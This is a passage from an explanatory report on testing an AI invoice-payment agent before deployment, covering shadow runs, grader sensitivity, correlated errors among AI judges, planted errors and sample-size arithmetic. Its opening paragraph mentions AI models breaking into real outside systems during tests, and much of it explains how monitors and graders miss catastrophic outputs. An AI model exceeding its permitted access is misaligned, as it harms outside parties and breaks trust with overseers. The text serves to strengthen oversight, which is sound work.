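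The firm must also check that the copy is separate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests because a configuration error had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale. Ce riscuri au descoperit* reports that some US banks began separating their test systems from their everyday systems after similar incidents at OpenAI. Before the payments firm starts, someone should try to reach the internet and the live payment system from inside the test environment and confirm that both attempts fail.

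### The missing reactions

Even a perfect copy of the firm's software doesn't include suppliers who answer emails. Suppose the AI needs to ask the supplier a question about 5% of invoices. In a shadow run nobody receives the question, so 10,000 cases a year stop halfway. These cases are probably riskier than average, because something about the invoice was odd enough to prompt a question. The firm should report them separately and not count them as clean trials.

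Some missing reactions matter more than others. The payments firm doesn't need to know whether an honest supplier would have pointed out an overpayment, because its definition counts the loss an output would cause if left uncorrected. It does need to know how the AI would handle a fraudster who answers its question with a convincing lie and then asks it to change the bank details. Fraudsters may also try new tricks once they learn that an AI reads the invoices, but they have no reason to do so during a shadow run.

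This problem has partial solutions. If the clerk asked the supplier the same question, the firm can pass the real answer to the AI. Staff can also play the supplier, though they may be less inventive than a real criminal. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, suggests combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how an AI's decisions would have turned out from past cases in which people happened to make the same decisions. Off-policy evaluation works poorly for catastrophic payments because clerks have hardly ever made them.

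Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that silent running can't show whether an AI system improves results once people act on its output. To find that out, the payments firm will eventually need to use some of the system's output live, with review, starting with small payments.

### Precedents in banking, medicine and business

US bank supervisors have not set a standard test for AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Under it, banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and generally validate the model before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks choose their own performance thresholds, and the guidance sets no minimum test length. It is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and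 agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a vendor's claim that its payment agent meets the guidance means little.

Medicine has more experience with shadow runs, usually called "silent trials". British hospital researchers ran an AI system for chest X-rays this way and used the results to prepare its safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But medicine has no standard method either, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field.

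A useless model can meet an acceptance criterion that counts only one kind of error. In the kidney study, Kwong and colleagues had set their model's cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. In the first silent trial it caught 100%, but only because it flagged every kidney as obstructed. An AI that paid no invoices would likewise pass a test that counted only catastrophic payments, so the payments firm needs a second criterion, such as the share of invoices the AI pays correctly and on time.

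Detailed public accounts of firms running business agents purely in shadow mode are hard to find. The closest examples mostly involve supervised live use. SF Express showed its system's answers to auditors, who still reviewed every case. The final version ran on fixed rules without calling a language model, so it is only a loose precedent for an AI agent. Salesforce planned a four-week rollout of its customer-support agent and limited the first week to 10% of logged-in users, so staff had fewer than 150 conversations to read. The online marketplace Taobao ran a 17-day randomised experiment with 647 customer-service workers, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Software sent the AI fewer than 10% of chats, so the experiment can't show how it would have handled the rest.

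All of these tests were small by the payments firm's standards. The last column of the table below uses the rule of three to show the lowest rate of catastrophic failure each test could have ruled out if its cases had been independent and none had failed catastrophically.

| Test | Length | Cases | Upper bound from a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce support agent, first week | 1 week | Under 150 | About 1 in 50 at best |
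| Kidney ultrasound, first silent trial | August to December 2020 | 523 kidneys | 1 in 174 |
| Great Ormond Street hospital stays | 6 months | 1,052 admissions | 1 in 351 |
| SF Express parcel audits | 22 days | 3,349 audits | 1 in 1,116 |

The payments firm handles about 4,000 invoices a week, so it would pass the largest of these tests in its first five working days.

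## Recognising catastrophic outputs when they occur

The rule of three assumes that the grader would notice any catastrophic output. If the payments firm's AI pays $1.5 million on a forged invoice and the grader believes the invoice is real, the firm will record the trial as having no catastrophe.

Grader sensitivity, or s, is the share of truly catastrophic outputs that the grader catches. If the failure rate is p, each trial has a probability of p × s of producing a catastrophic output that the grader catches. A clean record of n trials limits p × s to about 3/n, so the limit on the failure rate itself is higher:

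upper bound = 3 ÷ (n × s)

| Grader sensitivity | Clean trials needed for an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after 200,000 clean payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 80% | 3,744 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 50% | 5,990 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 20% | 14,978 | 1 in 13,000 |

If a grader misses one catastrophe in five, the firm needs 25% more trials, which many firms could manage. Errors that the grader never catches are a bigger problem. If nobody can recognise a well-forged invoice, even ten million clean trials provide no evidence about how often the AI pays one. The firm should therefore estimate the grader's sensitivity separately for each kind of catastrophe and use the lowest figure unless it knows how common each kind is.

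### How much graders miss

Automated graders can miss most errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects. Many of the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the gate might do better on ordinary orders.

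The AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use these notes. It checked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. The scoring form also had no category for wrong carts or missing confirmations, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes on those under "brand voice". A firm can look for this kind of fault before a parallel run by putting some known catastrophic outputs through the whole grading process and checking that each one fails.

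Careful people also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect.

People also get worse at spotting things as those things become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes among seven students did even worse, because a vote misses any cell that most of the voters miss. Professional graders might do better than students, but researchers have found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. At the payments firm's limit, catastrophic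 payments would be 200,000 times rarer than those cells.

### False alarms

A grader can catch more catastrophes by flagging anything doubtful, but it will then flag more harmless outputs. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. In 30,000 trials it will raise about 300 false alarms, which people will have to check by hand. Over a full year at the payments firm, it will raise about 2,000. If the AI doing the work exactly meets the firm's tolerance, there will be one real catastrophe among roughly 20,000 flags over a decade, and the people checking them may well have stopped looking carefully before it appears.

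*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where an AI model labels a daily sample of content. If 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeller to raise as few false alarms as possible while still catching enough violations.

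The payments firm, unlike Pinterest, should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer catastrophic errors. Pinterest normally reports the flagged share as its estimate, so false alarms inflate the result. At the payments firm, a person checks every flag, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss, while a miss could hide a $1 million loss.

### Comparing the AI with the clerks

Comparing the AI's payments with the clerks' is a cheap way to detect errors, but graders who look only at the 4,000 disputed payments a year will miss every mistake that both the AI and the clerks make.

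The comparison misses a catastrophic error when the AI and the clerks make the same mistake on the same invoice. This would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent, but a case that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Suppose half of the AI's catastrophic payments come from forged invoices, and the clerks fall for 40% of the same forgeries. The comparison will then miss 20% of the catastrophic payments, so its sensitivity will be 80% even if graders settle every disagreement correctly.

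*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of whether people who work independently make independent mistakes. Engineers at the time hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority's answer. Some also suggested testing programs by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Comparing the AI with the clerks takes the same shortcut.

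Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

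About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

A clerk and an AI system probably differ more than two computer science students do, but they read the same invoice and use the same supplier list, so a forgery or a wrong record can mislead both. The payments firm can't establish whether they fail independently by counting joint failures, because it would need to see many catastrophic payments first. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that when failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately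 written programs fail independently.

### Using one AI model to grade another

AI models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct, which made weaker models look better than they were.

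Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help much, because they shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

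Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. A firm looking for rare catastrophic outputs could instead flag an output whenever any judge objects, but it would get many false alarms, because the small models were right only 66% of the time.

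Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and reports that both tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing work from one to the other brought only small gains. Agreement with people also doesn't prove that a judge catches catastrophic errors. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but its task was to choose the better of two pieces of work, not to detect such errors.

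### Checking in stages

The payments firm can combine several imperfect checks, starting with fixed rules. One is the program that sends graders every payment of $1 million or more, roughly 1,000 a year if the AI makes few mistakes. A second program can compare the recipient, account, amount and currency with the purchase order and the supplier list.

Fixed rules are consistent and easy to inspect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used them instead of an AI judge to label agents' logs, and experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. But rules can miss errors when the records they rely on are wrong. For example, if a fraudster has already persuaded someone to change a supplier's bank details, the fraudulent payment will match the supplier list.

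Next, an AI judge can read the full record of each episode and flag anything doubtful, such as an email that contains the supplier list. People then decide whether each flagged episode is a catastrophe. The test counts a catastrophe only if the judge flags it and people recognise it, so the firm has to multiply the sensitivities of the two stages. If the judge flags 95% of catastrophes and people recognise 90% of those, overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

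The second stage should not dismiss cases too easily. In another batch of coffee orders, Zhang and colleagues had reviewers raise 147 suspected problems and a sceptical second reviewer try to refute each one. The second reviewer confirmed 85, refuted 22 and left 40 unresolved. This is a good way to remove false alarms, but for catastrophic outputs the firm should count unresolved cases as failures until someone shows that they are harmless.

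Finally, graders should audit a random sample of the cases that nothing flagged, including those where the AI and the clerk agree. This catches some shared mistakes, but finding none is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. Suppose graders check 10,000 of the 196,000 payments on which both agree and find no catastrophe. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate for those payments is about 1 in 3,300, which allows for up to about 59 catastrophic payments a year. Checking every agreed payment of $1 million or more is less work and covers any individual overpayment large enough to count as catastrophic.

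The random audit still helps find failures that nobody wrote a rule for. It matters more to firms whose AI writes reports, because no simple filter can pick out the dangerous reports. These firms can audit their riskiest cases more often, as Dobi and colleagues do, as long as every case has some chance of selection and they reweight the results.

### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

A firm can measure grader sensitivity by planting catastrophic outputs among the real ones and counting how many the graders catch. The payments firm might do it like this:

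1. Someone outside the grading team prepares 100 bad payments covering wrong currencies, duplicates, forged invoices and changed bank details. Real incidents and near misses make better models than invented errors, which tend to be too obvious.
2. The firm mixes them into the graders' normal work. Graders know that some payments are fake, but not which ones.
3. Someone counts the catches, overall and for each type of error, and removes the planted payments from the results.

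If graders catch 80 of the 100, the best estimate of sensitivity is 80%, but the firm can say with 95% confidence only that it is above 72%. Using 72% raises the upper bound after 200,000 clean payments to 1 in 48,000. That bound combines two estimates, each at 95% confidence, so overall confidence may be as low as 90%. To claim 95% overall, the firm can calculate each at 97.5%, which gives a bound of 1 in 38,000.

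Planted errors can also keep graders alert. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes in images with known answers and tells workers how they did on them. Raising the share of cancerous cells among those images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, even though the share among the other images stayed at 20%. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The payments firm should plant errors at the same rate throughout the run. If it plants many in the first week and then stops, the graders will probably become less watchful, and the sensitivity measured that week will be too high an estimate for the rest of the run.

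Planting forged invoices can also test the comparison with the clerks. The firm gives the same forgeries to the AI and the clerks, and blocks the actual payments. If the AI approves ten of them and the clerks approve four of those ten, the comparison would have caught the other six.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

When failures are fairly common, a firm can estimate their rate without settling every flag. A judge flags a share s of the bad outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If p is the true failure rate, then:

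flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, so s was 87.1%, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, so f was 3.2%. Suppose a judge with those error rates flags 10% of a firm's reports as seriously wrong:

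p = (0.100 − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032) = 8.1%

The correction is nearly useless for rare failures. If the judge flags 3.3% of the reports, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.1%. But three false alarms in 94 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, so the real failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives a negative number, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate then can't be estimated without separate human checks.

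The payments firm can avoid this problem by having people check every flag. If they never confirm a false alarm, f is zero, and the failure rate is the confirmed rate divided by s. For example, two confirmed catastrophes in 200,000 payments at 80% sensitivity suggest a true total of about 2.5, or 1 in 80,000 payments.

Recent research has made the correction more rigorous. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit by converting it into a limit on the flag rate:

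flag limit = f + (s − f) × failure limit

They then lower the flag limit to allow for uncertainty about s and f. With the error rates above and 10,000 judged reports, a failure limit of 5% gives a flag limit of 7.4%, which the allowance lowers to 4.5%. A very good system would probably pass, since the judge would flag only about 3.2% of its reports. With a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, the final flag limit is below 0.3%, so even a perfect system would almost certainly fail.

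More hand-labelled examples would reduce the allowance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide them between good and bad outputs. When failures are rare, its formula implies that most of the labels should go to good outputs, because the false-alarm rate causes nearly all the uncertainty. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that chooses which cases people should label and stays valid whenever they stop labelling. In a test that measured misinformation in a set of headlines, it needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the next best method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the saving may not carry over to rare failures.

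A firm should also remeasure the judge's error rates whenever it changes the AI system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model judge two others' answers to biology questions. The gap between s and f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the judge's error rates from one model's answers for both models can make the worse model look better.

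### Harm that takes months to appear

The coffee agent's judge was weakest on errors that become visible only over several messages, such as when a customer says "confirm my order" and the agent has lost track of which order they mean. Some business errors take much longer to show. A contract without a cap on price rises may look harmless until the supplier doubles its prices, and a sales forecast that is far too high causes harm when unsold stock piles up. A firm that counts such trials as clean after three months may not have waited long enough.

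One way to handle delay is to treat it as lower sensitivity. Suppose a firm has used 3,000 AI-drafted contracts for six months without trouble, and 60% of its past contract disasters came to light within six months. Setting the sensitivity, s, to 0.6 gives an upper bound of 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. The 60% figure is probably too high, because the firm's records leave out disasters nobody has discovered yet.

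Nobody signs the AI's contracts in a shadow run, so waiting won't reveal a bad one. Lawyers can instead use a checklist to look for dangerous or missing terms in each draft. The firm can also give the AI the facts behind old contracts that ended in expensive disputes and see whether it repeats the terms that caused them. Forecasts are easier to check because the firm can save them without acting on them and compare them with what happens. The firm should decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe, such as a forecast that would have left it with more than $1 million of unsold stock.

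For payments, the delay is usually shorter. If a fraudster receives money meant for a supplier, the supplier will probably complain within weeks. This helps even in a shadow run, because if the clerk and the AI both accepted the same forged invoice, the complaint will expose both mistakes. The payments firm should therefore keep each trial open until the supplier's next statement matches its books, and recheck the AI's version whenever a clerk's payment turns out to be wrong.

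## Working out how many clean trials are needed

The payments firm wants evidence that no more than one in 2,000,000 of its AI's payments is catastrophic. The number of clean trials needed depends on that limit and on how confident the firm wants to be. The numbers below assume that graders catch every catastrophe and that the trials are independent, so most real tests will need more trials.

### Where the rule of three comes from

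The chance that a system with failure rate p gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 2.996. Rounding that to 3 gives the rule of three, which works in both directions:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

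clean trials needed ≈ 3 ÷ limit

The shortcut slightly overstates the upper bound on the risk. After 30 clean trials it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the number of trials grows.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the 3 becomes 4.6. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only 54% more trials, while a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

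At 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the test, so if 100 firms each tested one, about five would get a clean record. The chance that a system with a clean record is over the limit can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 1,000 firms each test a system, and 990 of the systems are just over the limit while the other 10 never fail. About 50 of the 990 will pass along with the 10 perfect ones, so five in six of the systems that pass will be over the limit.

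### What the checking costs

Firms whose AI writes reports or analyses need experts to read them. For the time and cost of reading each deliverable, the table uses the averages from GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), 109 minutes and $86.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% | Cost of expert review at 95% | Expert time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | $26,000 | 540 hours |
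| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $258,000 | 5,400 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | $2.6 million | 54,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | $26 million | 540,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | $258 million | 5.4 million hours |

Many firms could afford the trials in the second row, which would take one expert a little under three years or ten experts about three months, but few could afford those in the third. A firm that produces 1,000 reports a year and has shown a limit of 1 in 1,000 has ruled out an average of more than about one catastrophic report a year. That limit may still be far too high.

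Payments are much cheaper to check. At $2 each, the 6 million clean trials the payments firm needs would cost $12 million, which is still as much as the firm would lose in 120 years from a system that exactly met its tolerance. Checking in stages would cost less, so the firm's harder problem is finding 6 million invoices.

### When a catastrophic output turns up

One catastrophic output raises the upper bound, but the test is still useful. If the firm finds k catastrophic outputs, the bound is the failure rate at which it would find k or fewer only 5% of the time.

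| Catastrophic outputs found | Upper bound after n trials | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Payments needed for a limit of 1 in 2,000,000 | Chance of passing for a system ten times better than the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 ÷ n | 2,995 | 6.0 million (30 years) | 74% |
| At most 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,742 | 9.5 million (47 years) | 92% |
| At most 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,294 | 12.6 million (63 years) | 97% |
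| At most 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 7,752 | 15.5 million (78 years) | 99% |

The last column shows the drawback of requiring a test with no failures. A system with one-tenth of the maximum acceptable error rate would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once during the shortest test, and a system with half that maximum rate would have a 78% chance. A firm that can run a longer test should consider allowing a failure or two, which would make it less likely to reject a good system by chance.

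If the payments firm finds one catastrophe in its first year, its upper bound is about 1 in 42,000, compared with 1 in 67,000 after a clean year. A system that exactly met the limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, so finding one doesn't prove that the AI is over the limit. Finding two would be strong evidence that it is, because a system at the limit would have about a 1 in 200 chance of that.

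After a catastrophe, the firm should fix the cause and restart its count of clean trials from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. This risk applies strongly to AI agents, because a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change how it handles invoices unrelated to the original mistake.

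Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that caused frequent failures had shown up early, and each remaining fault caused failures so rarely that removing it made little difference.

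### Looking at the results before the end

Testing usually exposes a bad system long before the full test is complete. If one in 20,000 of the AI's payments is catastrophic, the payments firm will find the first one after about five weeks on average, and can then stop the test. Only a system whose rate of catastrophic errors is near or below the limit is likely to need the decades of testing in the table.

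Managers can check the results early without weakening the test, as long as the system can pass at only one point. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a rule that requires 2,995 clean trials, they can look every day and end the test at the first catastrophe, because neither gives the system an extra chance to pass.

The problem starts when the firm keeps going after a failure in the hope of a better result. A firm that recalculates its upper bound after every trial, and stops as soon as the bound falls to 1 in 1,000, will stop after 2,995 trials if it has found no catastrophes. If it has found one, it will stop after 4,742, and so on down the table. A system that exactly meets the limit gets a new chance to pass at each of these points:

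| Longest test the firm will run | Failures allowed by then | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 trials | None | 5.0% |
| 4,742 trials | 1 | 7.6% |
| 6,294 trials | 2 | 9.4% |
| 7,752 trials | 3 | 10.8% |

So a firm that extends its test up to three times can claim only about 89% confidence. If it could keep extending the test indefinitely, the system would be certain to pass eventually. Starting again after every bad quarter causes the same problem, but more severely.

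The firm can extend the test after a catastrophe if it plans for this in advance. One simple method is to divide the 5% risk of a wrong pass between two stages. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the system passes at the first stage if it completes 3,688 trials without a catastrophe. If it has exactly one, the firm continues to a total of about 5,570 trials, and the system passes if it has no further catastrophes. Each stage has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system that exactly meets the limit, so the firm can still claim 95% confidence. When the first stage is clean, this method takes 23% more trials than a test with no planned extension.

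### Why one catastrophe in ten years takes thirty years to rule out

The payments firm's limit of 1 in 2,000,000 requires 5,991,464 clean trials at 95% confidence. The firm handles 200,000 payments a year, so a parallel run on every live invoice would take 30 years, or 46 years at 99% confidence.

The same relationship holds for any firm. If a firm handles V cases a year and tolerates one catastrophe in T years, its limit is one in T × V cases:

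clean trials needed ≈ 3 × T × V

years of parallel running ≈ (3 × T × V) ÷ V = 3T

The testing time needed doesn't depend on the volume of payments. A bank with a hundred times as many payments would collect trials a hundred times faster, but to limit catastrophes to one in ten years it would also need a failure rate a hundred times lower, so it would still need 30 years of clean trials.

Managers can also use the result in reverse to judge a claim. A clean run of Y years shows that catastrophes occur at most about once every Y ÷ 3 years at the same volume of work. A clean three-month pilot rules out a rate above about one catastrophe a month, and a clean year rules out a rate above about three a year.

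Confining the risk to fewer invoices makes the test cheaper but no shorter. Suppose an exposure cap leaves all the catastrophic risk from single payments in the 1,000 largest invoices a year. The limit on the catastrophic error rate among those invoices is then 1 in 10,000, and the firm needs 29,956 clean trials. That is still 30 years of large invoices, but checking them at $2 each costs about $60,000 rather than $12 million.

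To finish sooner, the firm needs cases from outside its current work. Replaying ten years of archived invoices would add 2 million trials. If all of them were clean, the upper bound would be about 1 in 670,000, or one catastrophe in a little over three years. Thirty similar firms using the same AI could reach 6 million trials in a year by pooling their results. How well either shortcut works depends on how closely the test invoices resemble those the firm will handle next. Waiting 30 years has the same weakness, because both the invoices and the AI will change in that time.

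### Comparing the AI with people

A firm may want to show that its AI causes fewer disasters than its staff. This takes far more trials than showing that the AI meets a fixed limit, because the firm has to measure two rates and the gap between them.

The usual formula for the number of trials in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two choices. The test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting the difference if it is real.

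Suppose that the AI fails catastrophically once in 10,000 cases and people fail twice:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

To compare the AI with people, the firm would need about 235,000 cases handled by each, whereas about 30,000 clean trials would show that the AI's rate was below 1 in 10,000. The comparison relies on counting catastrophes, and even in a test of this size the AI would produce only about 24 and people about 47. With much smaller counts, the gap could easily be luck. A bigger difference would be easier to detect, so if people failed ten times as often as the AI, about 10,700 cases in each group would be enough.

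At the payments firm's failure rates, the comparison is impractical. To distinguish an AI that fails once in 2,000,000 payments from clerks who fail twice as often, the firm would need 47 million payments from each, or 235 years of work.

Giving the AI and the clerks the same invoices may slightly reduce the number of cases the firm needs. When both fail on the same invoice, the failure doesn't affect the difference between them, so the firm can ignore it. The firm would need about a third as many cases if the AI failed only on invoices where the clerks also failed, but just as many if they never failed on the same invoice.

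The firm can compare the AI with its clerks on smaller losses. If clerks lose more than $10,000 on 2 in 10,000 invoices and the AI does so on 1 in 10,000, a parallel run will reach the 235,000 invoices needed to detect the difference in about 14 months. The result would be useful, but an AI that makes fewer $10,000 mistakes than the clerks could still make more $1 million ones.

### How likely a failure is in the next batch

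Managers often want to know how likely the AI is to cause a catastrophe next year, which an upper bound doesn't provide. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. The tester then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the results.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability density of the failure rate p becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which puts most of the weight on low rates. Multiplying this by the chance that the next m trials are clean, (1 − p)ᵐ, and adding up over all values of p gives:

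chance that the next m trials are clean = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the chance of at least one failure in the next m trials after n clean ones is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for software that runs continuously. After t hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one.

For the payments firm, the formula gives:

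| Clean record so far | Chance that the next year is clean | Chance that the next ten years are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 9% |
| 10 years | 91% | 50% |
| 30 years | 97% | 75% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic. Under a uniform prior, the firm starts out believing that the AI is as likely to fail on more than half of its payments as on less than half, and that the AI has only a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of meeting the limit. A firm that has watched a modern AI system pay a few hundred invoices would be unlikely to believe that. Littlewood and Strigini also call their version of this prior "rather unrealistic".

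A more optimistic prior creates a different problem. In their example, an engineer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one case they work through, the engineer would have to believe before the test that the chance was 46%, and 1,000 clean hours would raise it to 50%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior, so the firm would need good evidence for that prior from outside the test.

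The uniform prior does agree with the rule of three on the upper bound. After n clean trials, it gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A manager who reads the bound as "we are 95% sure the rate is below this" is therefore reasoning as if they held a uniform prior, whether or not they would defend it.

### What safety engineers found

Engineers reached these limits in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. Getting a clean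 record long enough for 95% confidence would take three times as long.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already fixed. They fitted a trend to data from six programs, in which each repair reduced the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed for each program to meet the aviation target would still have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years.

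Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for business AI. Engineers can test years of work in a short time if the system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard would take 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, partly because someone also has to check whether each answer is correct.

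An AI that pays invoices is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, since many copies can work at once. The payments firm's test takes decades because the firm runs out of real invoices and checking outputs takes longer than producing them.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the more tests engineers ran, the more the result depended on the accuracy of the simulation and of the program that judged the answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a nuclear reactor proposed for Britain could fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B power station 20 years before.

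Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had set no fixed ceiling on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, though other writers had often credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The ceiling depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. For example, a firm can test a limit of 1 in 2,000,000 if it can get 6 million representative trials, but not if it can get only 3,000.

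Extremely reliable systems do exist. Littlewood and Strigini's first paper mentions the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because many copies had been in use for a long time. For systems without such a record, the paper suggests designing the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Britain's nuclear guidelines took this approach by barring engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The payments firm's exposure cap works on the same principle.

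### Failure-free demands in IEC 61508

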